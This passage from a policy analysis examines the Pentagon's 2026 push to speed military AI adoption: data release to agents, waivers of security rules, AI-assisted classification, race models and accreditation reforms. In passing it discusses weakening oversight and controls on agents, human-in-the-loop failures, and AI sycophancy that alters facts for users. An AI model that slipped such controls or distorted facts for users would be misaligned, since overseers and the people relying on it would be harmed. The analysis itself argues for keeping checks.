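Other law limits that outcome. The exception in Obama's order for intelligence sources and methods still applies, and a statute that Hegseth cannot override makes the director of national intelligence responsible for protecting them. Intelligence officers can cite both in their seven-day justification. A logistics office has no comparable exemption, so the memo probably puts more pressure on offices to share ordinary Secret records than to share the most closely held intelligence.

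### Agents as "cleared users"

An agent cannot hold a clearance, so a "cleared user" must presumably be a person. But Hegseth clearly expects agents to use the data. He wants it unlocked for "AI exploitation", and two of his seven priority projects, which he calls Pace-Setting Projects, are about building agents. Agent Network covers battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a way to build office agents quickly and securely.

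A second memo from the same day is more explicit. It converts Advana, the Pentagon's main analytics platform, into a War Data Platform that will give "agentic AI and other applications" standardized and secure access to data, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The CDAO describes the platform's purpose similarly on its website.

The two memos are compatible if a cleared person counts as the user and the agent works on that person's behalf. This is sensible for one officer with one agent, but harder to apply when five thousand people share an agent, because Hegseth does not say whether each of them needs a valid purpose for everything the agent can read or only for the answers they receive. He also does not say whose clearance and purpose count when an agent runs unattended overnight.

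The uses of data also change after its release. The Navy might release its fuel records so that an agent can estimate supplies, and a month later someone might ask the same agent which ships have been running short. The data has not moved and the user may be cleared to Secret, but the Navy never considered that question, and the memo does not require a new check.

Hegseth complains that the Pentagon's "developers and operators" cannot exploit its data, so he seems to regard both as users. A developer can plausibly claim to need an entire database to build and test an agent, whereas an operator may need just one answer from it.

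The CDAO could deal with most of these questions by attaching conditions to each release, such as naming the agent and the task, setting an expiry date and requiring a log of every query. Hegseth left it free to set such conditions but did not require them.

### "Imperfect alignment" and the monthly figures

Hegseth tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment. In AI research, the word means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the phrase that way. On this reading, Hegseth is telling officials to tolerate some systems that do not behave as intended.

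By "imperfect alignment," Hegseth may instead have meant incomplete agreement among officials, since elsewhere in the memo "align" refers to consistency with the president's plans and with department policy. The phrase could then mean fielding a system before every office has consented, including the offices that own the data. Either reading weakens a security check, making it easier to field an agent that fails a behavioral test in the first case and to override a data owner's objection in the second. Hegseth offers no evidence for the ranking and sets no level of risk at which it would stop applying.

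The monthly reports encourage officials to act on the ranking. The CDAO must measure how quickly each priority project deploys its systems and completes its operational cycles, and report the results to the deputy secretary and the research under secretary. It must also rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on measured usage and effect on missions.

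The memo does not call for a matching count of leaks, excessive permissions or releases that the data's owner opposed. Security offices may collect such figures separately. But a project manager who waits two weeks for the Navy to remove sensitive lines from its records will look slower in the monthly report than one who takes the full set, and the report will not show that the first manager was more careful.

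The Navy adopted the same ranking in July 2026. Its *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence* repeats the "imperfect alignment" wording and makes "mean time to effect", the average time from operational data to a battlefield result, its main measure, as GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* reports. Security markings and access controls are one of the five stages in that process, and the Navy plans to automate them. Automation could shorten the stage without weakening security, but looser controls could also shorten it, and the average would not distinguish between the two.

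The Navy also wants to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Junior commanders know their missions well and can decide quickly, but they are less likely to see the combined effect when twenty units each release harmless data to the same agent.

DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that a new AI War Council is to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment. The Navy must set up the council by the end of December 2026. There is a good case for deciding in peacetime which rules to relax in a war, since officials then have time to consider the consequences. Much depends on details that are not yet public, such as who declares that the wartime rules apply and when they expire. Hegseth has already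 told the whole department to approach risk as if it were at war.

### What the Barrier Removal Board has waived

Hegseth relies on the Barrier Removal Board to deal with obstacles caused by rules rather than by reluctant data owners. The research under secretary runs the board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements or send a problem to more senior officials for immediate resolution.

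The Board can waive rules that the Pentagon made for itself, such as a departmental test procedure. It cannot waive an act of Congress or the need-to-know requirement, which rests on presidential orders that bind Hegseth too. But it could arguably waive some of the department's own steps for checking need to know, which would leave officials with the same duty but fewer ways to make sure they have met it.

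An essay from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, welcomes the Board as a body that will say no to the bureaucracy instead of to the people building things. It blames delays on thousands of little-known internal rules. Large organizations do accumulate rules, often because nobody has the authority to drop them. A Board that meets monthly and has that authority could eliminate a lot of useless work. The Board would be more likely to recognize useful rules if someone were there to defend them, but Hegseth does not say who sits on it or whether the office that wrote a rule gets a hearing.

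WashingtonExec (2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, observes that the memo mentions no compensating controls for the waivers. A compensating control is a substitute for a removed safeguard. For example, if the Board let a project skip part of a security review, it could limit the agent to reading files and require a person to approve anything the agent writes. The Board may be attaching such conditions, but it does not have to.

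Public sources do not show what the Board has waived. As of early December 2026, there was no public list of its decisions, and the memo does not require even the yearly count of waivers that Biden's framework did. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with the long-overdue removal of non-statutory barriers and describe the Board's powers over testing, contracting and hiring, but they do not name any waivers. The Board has the power to waive security rules, but there is no public evidence that it has waived one.

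There is also little public evidence of the results. The priority projects had to hold their first demonstrations by July 9, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They argue that the Board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem", because the Pentagon is short of engineers, computing power and people who can evaluate models. The missed deadline fits their argument, though the projects may also have been late because the Board waived too little.

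The Pentagon has since become less open about the organisation that runs these programs. On November 13, 2026, following an order from Trump on terminology, it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The office's redesigned website names only its two most senior officials. A data owner with doubts about a Maven request would want to know who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running it.

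### AI in classification decisions

The CDAO can release data only to people with the right clearance, so a document's classification limits who may receive it. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an AI system that would help the Pentagon make and manage those classifications. Officials have until early April 2027 to begin using it on a small scale, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The Air Force developed the system, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), and the Air Force secretary will oversee the pilot.

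Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems, slow innovation and make it harder for forces to work together. He also argues that late releases erode the public's trust. According to an official notice from August, hundreds of officials are authorized to classify information, and their old software produces outdated guidance, frequent over-classification and many errors. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

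If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first judgement that a piece of information needs protection, and Obama's order reserves it for designated officials. The reference could be just a searchable record of their decisions, which would help people mark new documents consistently. It could also be a system whose suggestions officials approve in bulk. It is unclear from Lawrence's account how much the AI will decide.

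The idea of an automated classification assistant is older than current language models. In *Transforming the Security Classification System*, the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, imagined a tool that would compare each new record with earlier ones and suggest a classification. If the record's author disagreed, security staff and classification officials would decide. But if a busy author accepted a wrong suggestion, nobody else would review it.

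Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, sees benefits in the pilot. He told Lawrence that automation could help correct documents that people have protected too heavily, too lightly or under the wrong label. He agrees with Feinberg that over-classification is a problem. It can keep information from allies who need it to coordinate with American forces, and recent wars have shown the advantage of moving information quickly. Wallin also thinks most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

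His main worry is that AI could make mistakes faster than people do and that nobody would catch them. If a tool processed the whole paper backlog and got one page in a hundred wrong, it would mislabel 1.4 million pages. Human officials might do worse, since the August notice mentions high error rates without giving a figure, so the pilot needs to measure the error rates of both. It also needs to count over-classification and under-classification separately, because a tool that corrected a thousand over-classified pages but exposed one agent's identity would still score very well on accuracy.

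Wallin also warns that faster sharing could put American information on allies' networks with weaker security, where an adversary might steal it. Faster declassification could let an adversary piece together a secret from many harmless documents. Inside the Pentagon, an AI agent on a Secret network would rely on ACME's markings to judge what it may show a user.

Wallin questioned whether the pilot would last long enough. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use or whether it had concerns about using them on sensitive information. Seven weeks after Feinberg's order, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way.

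## The competition argument, premise by premise

The Pentagon officials who carry out Hegseth's strategy defend it with the competition argument, which holds that security gates delay AI and that the delay helps China more than the gates protect the US. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy at the CDAO, told an intelligence symposium in April 2026 that the military was in a "race" and could not keep taking five to ten years to bring in new technology. Robert Malpass, the office's deputy for intelligence, agreed, saying, "I'm on team 'Go Fast.'" According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, Mapes also argued that moving slowly and avoiding risks is not safe, because adversaries may then overtake the US.

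Mapes has a good point about safety. An official who withholds an ATO avoids one danger but accepts another that is harder to see. Leaks are investigated, but if a brigade plans a deployment on spreadsheets because its agent is still waiting for approval, nobody investigates why the spare parts arrived late. Officials who judge gates only by the incidents they prevent will therefore keep too many. Hegseth tried to correct for this in January by saying that the Pentagon would treat barriers to data sharing, accreditation and testing as "operational risks", as Lopez reported.

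The argument works only if four things are true. The military that adopts AI faster must gain the advantage. China must be adopting it faster than the US, or with fewer checks. Security gates must cause much of the American delay. And the advantage lost through delay must outweigh the risk added by removing the gates.

### Whether the faster adopter wins

The best public evidence that adoption brings an advantage comes from Operation Epic Fury, a campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of the campaign. He said the systems had also cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

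These results show that AI can make a large military much faster. They are weaker evidence about China, which has far more AI of its own than Iran does. Stanley also did not report how many of the strikes were mistakes. He described Maven's history as a "seven-year journey" that began in 2017, and said the breakthrough came when engineers sat with analysts and built tools around how those analysts made decisions. His account does not attribute Maven's progress to skipping reviews.

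Many supporters of speed care more about how widely a military uses AI than about who has it first. Plumb and Horowitz, two former Pentagon officials, argue in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that adoption at scale will decide the military contest with China, and that the Pentagon keeps producing impressive pilot projects that never spread. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* likewise attributes past failures to poor adoption rather than a lack of inventions.

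The distinction affects which gates are worth changing. If being first matters most, every month of review is harmful. If breadth matters more, the worst gate is one that forty offices each repeat for the same system, and reciprocity would eliminate the repeats while keeping the original check. Breadth also depends on whether people can use the tools they have. Stanley reported more than 1.2 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, and training for more than 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users.

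Being first matters most in cyber operations. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued in July 2025 that AI makes software easier both to attack and to defend, and that the first mover's advantage is "significant but perishable". A military that repairs its software before a rival finds the flaws is much safer than one that repairs it a month later. On ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon already knew AI was important and now needed to act.

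In most office and logistics work, a military that adopts AI later can still catch up. If China's army starts using AI to estimate its fuel needs six months before the US Army does, American brigades go without better estimates for those six months. China would gain a lasting lead only if early use taught its officers something that latecomers could not learn quickly.

A lead in the models themselves is hard to keep. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This finding supports the case for broad adoption, since a rival cannot copy an army's skill at using models from the models' outputs. It also weakens the case for taking large risks to get a new model a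 few weeks early.

Two papers from RAND, a research institute, question the idea of a single race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes a marathon in which a country's progress depends on its accumulated gains from AI, less the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles frequent accidents well could overtake one that took an early lead. Jackson's scenarios show how this could happen but not how likely it is. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could endanger the US by driving an all-out race. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most mental work, so their warning applies only loosely to an agent that orders spare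 parts.

### China's pace and China's checks

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI to track ships and submarines, defend networks, combine data from many sensors and help commanders make decisions. Most projects had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months.

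The Chinese figure of three to six months is the time allowed for buying what is often a small experiment, while the five to ten years that Mapes described is for bringing something new into the military. A fairer comparison is with the CDAO's own flexible contracts, which Stanley said the office could now award in as little as 45 days. Probasco and colleagues also caution that the requests do not show whether vendors produced anything that the PLA adopted.

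Contract awards are a step closer to adoption. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Probasco and colleagues work, analyzed 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were firms reporting no state ownership, and most of those firms were founded after 2010. The PLA is evidently buying from companies outside the old defense industry, as the Pentagon wants to do. But state-owned firms and research institutions with defense ties took eleven of the top fifteen places. The center also found that smaller, newer firms still faced barriers.

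There is also some evidence of use. Two House committees reported in November 2026 that the PLA was using the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training exercises, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees also reported that the PLA had explored using Chinese models for AI agents and software development on isolated internal networks. "Explored" could mean anything from a trial to regular use, and isolation is itself a security limit because it prevents an agent from sending files outside the network.

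Many Chinese defense specialists feared that the PLA trailed the US military in fielding AI, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET's analysis of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defense engineers and academics. They complained about poor military data, insecure networks and weak testing, and many had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war. Those articles predate the current generation of models, and specialists who want larger budgets have a reason to describe their own side as backward, as do American officials.

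Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds that China depends on foreign chips, may not have enough skilled staff, and centralizes military decisions in a way that could limit its use of AI advice. A commander who must refer every decision upward gains little from an agent that answers in seconds, however quickly that agent was approved.

The claim that China has fewer checks is harder to test because the PLA does not publish its accreditation rules. Public evidence suggests both haste and caution. In March 2026, Chinese authorities warned state firms and government agencies against installing OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, on office computers. Some notices banned it, while others required prior approval. One person familiar with the notices told Bloomberg that the ban extended to the families of military personnel (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*,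 The Star, 2026).

An American security officer would recognize the authorities' concern. OpenClaw needs broad access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can communicate externally. Tom's Hardware reports in *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* that China's national vulnerability database also issued security guidelines for it. Meanwhile, cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on it. So a Chinese official could cite one part of the government to justify speed and another to justify delay, much as an American official can.

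The PLA's newspaper has been cautious too. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to alter facts to suit a user's biases, a "severe threat". The newspaper has maintained for years that AI cannot replace commanders, although Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the military may no longer be able to keep that promise. An editorial is poor evidence of what units do, but this caution is hard to reconcile with the idea of a military that has stopped worrying about whether its AI works.

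Stanley's testimony also casts doubt on the claim that China is adopting AI faster. He told Congress that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their adversaries' only winning strategy was to compete for control of the means of producing AI, such as energy and computing power. Plumb and Horowitz disagree and warn that Chinese adoption is accelerating, but they give no rate for either country. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the PLA is experimenting quickly and widely, and that the US cannot count on it to be slow. It does not show that China has adopted more AI or that it checks AI less.

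### What else holds the Pentagon up

When current and former officials explain past delays in detail, they mostly describe problems other than accreditation and testing. Those steps do take time, though, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls faster accreditation the decisive part of Hegseth's strategy.

Stanley blamed isolated programs that kept soldiers away from developers and delivered tools that were obsolete or solved the wrong problem. He also said flexible contracts used to take years to award and new computing infrastructure took three to five years to come online. Danzig put the shortage of AI expertise among senior officials first, and also criticized budgets and promotions that favor land, sea and air forces over cyber. Plumb and Horowitz pointed to the slow budget process and the decision to place the CDAO under the research office. They said concerns about military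 AI sometimes delayed its spread, but called the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

Their counterexample is a program to connect commanders across the services. It reached a minimum usable version in eighteen months and began deploying worldwide six months later, while the Pentagon's rules on human oversight were in force. This shows that a large AI program can move quickly without being exempted from every safeguard, though one success cannot show that every safeguard adds little delay.

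Old networks and a lack of training are further complications. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs DISA and commands the Pentagon's cyber defense, said in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. He also said he would not allow an agent onto them if its operators did not understand what it was doing (Harper, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). His example was an agent that changes a network setting and cuts off an infantryman's radio during a firefight.

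Stanton would be refusing because nobody had taught the operators enough about networks to explain the agent, though on a list of delayed projects his refusal would look like a security delay. Waiving his approval would get the agent running sooner but leave the infantryman exposed to the same error. Training the operators would remove the delay and much of the danger. Other missed dates have no obvious connection to security. For example, critics blamed the missed July 2026 deadline for the priority projects on a shortage of engineers and computing power.

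Delays also overlap. Suppose a project needs a nine-month security review and must wait six months for servers, and both start on the same day. Abolishing the review would get the system running three months sooner, not nine, because the servers would still take six months to arrive. Measuring how much delay the gates cause requires figures on how long each project waited for each approval and what else it was waiting for at the time. Hegseth and Stanley have not published those figures.

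### When a gate is worth the delay

The last premise is a comparison between two losses, and a simple inequality makes it easier to see what each side must show. A gate is worth keeping if

(p0 − p1) × L > v × d

where p0 is the chance of a breach without the gate, p1 is the chance with it, L is the loss from a breach, v is the value of having the system for one month, and d is the number of months by which the gate delays it. The left side is the loss that the gate prevents on average. The right side is the value that the military gives up by waiting.

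The numbers in the table below are invented, and only their proportions matter. In every row, the gate cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 4%.

| Invented case | L | v | d | Loss prevented | Value given up | Keep the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gate | 100 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 | No |
| Same gate, made faster | 100 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Slow gate, agent with broad access | 300 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 9 | Yes |
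| Fast gate, agent with narrow access | 30 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | No |
| Fast gate, urgent system | 100 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | No |

In the first case the supporters of speed are right. The gate prevents more than half of the breaches, but that doesn't justify a nine-month delay. The break-even point for these numbers is six months, so cutting the delay to three would make the gate worth keeping, even if the reviewers checked the same things. Speeding up a slow gate is therefore a better option than removing it, provided that somebody can do so.

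Broad access changes the answer again, because breaching an agent that can open every unit's records can expose far more than breaching one limited to a single brigade's. With L at 300, even the nine-month gate is worth keeping. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology* recounts an earlier report in which Danzig made the same point about networks, warning that concentrating data greatly increases what a single successful attack can steal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute otherwise supports Hegseth's strategy, but it lists forced data sharing first among the ways the strategy could fail, because spreading access widely increases the harm from a compromise as well as the military's capability.

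Need-to-know limits can therefore support fast approval. If a data owner limits an agent to a few files, a breach does little damage, and officials can reasonably approve the agent after a lighter review. If the owner opens the whole database, the case for a thorough review is much stronger. Adoption orders that push for both wider access and quicker approval weaken review when the wider access makes it more important.

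The competition argument also tends to count the time China may gain when an American system arrives late, but not what China gains when its spies break into that system. The second gain may be larger. Probasco and colleagues list what states get from cyber espionage: copies of valuable technology, ways to counter it, an understanding of enemy war plans, a baseline of normal activity, and information about particular people. If the brigade's supply agent leaked its records, Chinese planners could learn how American forces move and how the agent works. The argument is incomplete unless L includes those gains.

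One strong reply from supporters of speed is that many gates barely reduce risk. If a review only confirms that somebody has filled in the right forms, p0 and p1 are almost equal and even a week's delay is too long. The same objection applies to tests of agent behavior, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners admit that current methods cannot reliably validate an agent. Critics who defend a gate need to show that it prevents breaches.

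Another reply is that v, the value of a month of use, is higher when the chance to use a system is about to pass, as Danzig believes it is in cyber defense. In the last row of the table, v is three times as high, and even a three-month gate is not worth the delay. Some agents would also make other systems safer by finding and repairing software flaws. Stanton said that the number of previously unknown flaws had grown tenfold and that fixed defenses would not work against AI-enabled attackers. Delaying an agent that repairs these flaws leaves the rest of the network exposed, so the gate could raise the risk of a breach elsewhere.

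The inequality treats each month of delay as lost for good. That is right if the system will be obsolete by a fixed date, but it overstates the loss if the military would start later and still use the system for just as many months. The inequality also treats breaches as independent, although a single flaw in a shared platform could expose hundreds of agents at once. Finally, it uses an average, which doesn't distinguish a common small loss from a rare disaster. A planner might reasonably give up more than the average loss to avoid losing the plans for a war.

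Officials also have options between keeping a gate and removing it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends "safe speed", in which the Barrier Removal Board would pair its waivers with continuous evaluation and auditable records, and the Pentagon would track how quickly a project can return to an earlier version. In the inequality, this would cut d while limiting the rise in p1 and L. The approach works better for a faulty update than for a leak, because restoring an earlier version can't recover information an adversary has already read.

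### Racing to the precipice

China's behavior might still change the calculation, since it could be rational to take more risk if a rival is about to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They had in mind teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI, but intended the model to apply to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

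In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

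Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε that its project will fail, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

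s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams at full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to one half, both choose complete safety. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then decides the winner and teams gain little by cutting corners.

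In this example, disaster is more likely if both teams know each other's capability. The leader then cuts its precautions just far enough that the other team has no reason to compete by taking even greater risks. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. The average lead between two teams with μ = 1 is one third, so the chance of disaster between bitter rivals rises from one half to two thirds.

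The most useful result for the competition argument is that a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. If Stanley is right that American forces excel at adoption, the US has room for more checks. The pressure to cut checks is greatest when the two sides are level, so an official who overestimates China's progress would take unnecessary risks.

People seem to behave roughly as this suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants' choices also depended on what their opponent had done before. The experiment tested people in a simplified game, so it doesn't show how defense ministries react to falling behind.

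The model fits military adoption badly in two respects. It has a single finishing line, whereas armies adopt thousands of systems over many years and can catch up on most of them. It also gives everyone 0 after a disaster, so a disaster hurts all the racers equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. But a leak of American war plans hurts the US and helps China, and the harm does not depend on whether the PLA tests its own agents. Chinese haste is a reason to drop an American gate only if it makes a month of American delay more harmful.

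The model may describe rivalry inside the Pentagon better than rivalry with China. Because the Pentagon ranks projects partly by speed, each project manager has a reason to cut precautions when other managers do. If an agent then leaks the Navy's fuel records, much of the harm falls on the Navy rather than on the manager who hurried. Officials could change that incentive without any agreement with China.

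*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when they can't see each other's capabilities. Secrecy reduces racing in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams make one choice and never meet again. In a contest that continues for years, each side has to see the other holding back before it can safely do the same.

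*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that supporters overestimate what the winner would gain. The first point partly applies to military AI, since Pentagon officials cite Chinese speed and Chinese planners can cite American speed. But the US cannot be sure that slower American adoption would slow the PLA, which has many reasons of its own for wanting the systems it requests.

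### Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

Danzig doubts that winning would make the US as safe as supporters of faster adoption expect. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts that the military has good reasons to seek superior technology but argues that superiority is not the same as security. He says complex and opaque systems that interact in new ways will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage. A stronger military may deter enemies from attacking, but that would not prevent accidents.

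Danzig also expects other countries to copy American inventions soon after they appear, often with lower safety standards and less money for precautions. Each advance then adds to the number of dangerous systems in the world and the ways they can interact. He concludes that we should expect progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control. He also thinks nobody can estimate this risk reliably. If he is right, neither supporters nor critics of the competition argument can put reliable numbers into the inequality.

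Danzig has little faith in the usual reassurance that a person will make the final decision. If software gathers, sorts and combines all the information that a commander sees, the commander is not an independent check on it. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) gives the Patriot missile system as an example of this problem. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer mistook a British jet for an enemy. The operator had the authority to override it but did not do so in time, and both crew members died. The Army then ordered batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood a later order and switched that mode back on. Its battery shot down an American plane, killing the pilot.

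Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, used before starting new programs. Staff had to estimate how long a major rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it. They also had to ask whether the US would regret having developed it if somebody leaked, stole or copied it, and whether any first-mover advantage would survive once a competitor followed. An official could ask the same questions about a supply agent in an afternoon. The answers would be a better guide to whether a delay matters than a general claim about racing China.

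Danzig's argument in *Technology Roulette* can be reconciled with his 2025 call for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. He wants the military to learn and use AI quickly, and he blames its slowness on missing expertise and rigid institutions. He also wants engineers to build safeguards into a system before anyone depends on it, because adding them afterwards is extremely expensive and may be impossible. He cites digital networks as a warning, since the military came to rely on them first and has been trying to secure them ever since. Access controls for agents are also easier to add early. A project with fifty users can easily record which files an agent may open, and for whom. Once fifty thousand people have built their daily work around an agent that can open everything, restricting it would interrupt that work, and a commander would have a good operational reason to refuse.

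## Faster accreditation since 2025: which reforms cut waiting and which cut checking

There is no official figure for how long accreditation takes, although the case for speeding it up depends on one. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) reports a search of public and internal government repositories that found no baseline times for the whole process or for any stage. People also measure from different starting points. A program manager counts from the contract award, an authorizing official from the arrival of a complete file, and a contractor from the day someone explains the requirements. Their figures for the same project can all be honest and still differ by a year or more.

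The partial figures suggest long waits. Carroll reports that a cybersecurity firm surveyed 20 of its own accreditation projects and found that they took up to 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for login credentials or access to a portal. In *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it*, Hunt (2025) writes from experience in several services that troops often wait months or even years for software. The Government Accountability Office has documented causes of delay rather than average times. In 2021, for example, it found that three of five weapons programs had awarded contracts without cybersecurity process requirements, so their contractors learned later what they had to do.

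Most of the delay in a first accreditation seems to come before anyone examines the system. In Carroll's notional timeline, based on practitioners' accounts, a disproportionate share of the time goes to finding an official with the right authority, getting into that official's portal and agreeing on which security controls apply. In her hypothetical case of an AI-enabled drone swarm, the assessor has one to two weeks to inspect the system and interview staff, and the file then waits in a queue for months. But testing can also be slow. The Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

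A slow review can still be lax. Authorizing officials answer for breaches but not for delays, so they can keep asking for documents at little risk to themselves, and program managers look for officials who ask for less. Some assessors audit the physical system, while others approve it over the phone. Carroll calls the worst reviews "compliance theater", in which assessors complete a checklist without understanding the risks.

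### Telling the two apart

A reform cuts waiting if reviewers answer the same questions about a system sooner, on equally good evidence. It cuts checking if nobody answers one of those questions any more, or if the answer rests on weaker evidence. For the brigade's supply agent, ending a four-month queue for a signature would cut waiting, while approving the agent without asking which databases it can open would cut checking.

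The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set mandatory timelines for accreditation, allow appeals against delays and report on its decisions twice a year. Officials must justify delays in writing, much as data owners must now justify refusals to the research under secretary. Carroll considers this the only reform that directly changes officials' incentives. The reports may also finally provide some reliable figures. But officials can meet a deadline either by clearing the queue faster or by checking each system less closely.

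The other reforms change the review itself:

| Reform | Reviewed before | Reviewed now | When a person decides | What it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity push, 2024 | A new file for each organisation | The first organisation's file, and how well it fits the new use | When each organisation adopts the system | Waiting, if someone examines the fit |
| Software Fast Track, 2025 | The vendor's software, by conventional means | The software, with help from AI tools | When an official accepts the risk | Waiting; checking too if officials defer to the tools |
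| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, 2025 | Often several hundred controls before launch | Critical controls, then continuous monitoring | Before launch, and when monitoring raises a problem | Waiting; checking too if monitoring fails |
| *Accelerated Mission Software*, 2026 | Separate assessments of shared software | Shared machine-readable evidence, with periodic independent tests | At authorization, and for AI-made changes to critical code | Mostly waiting |
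| Project Gatekeeper, 2026 | Products from vendors that found a sponsor | Any eligible vendor's code, by an automated pipeline | Unclear for Gatekeeper; after the scan on a related Army platform | Waiting, and probably some checking of agents |

### Reciprocity since 2024

*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office that the Pentagon had only partly created a process for reciprocity, in which officials reuse each other's security assessments. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook of January 2024 encouraged this reuse and told officials to take disputes to the chief information officer. Congress then told the department to write a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis that another part of the military had already authorized.

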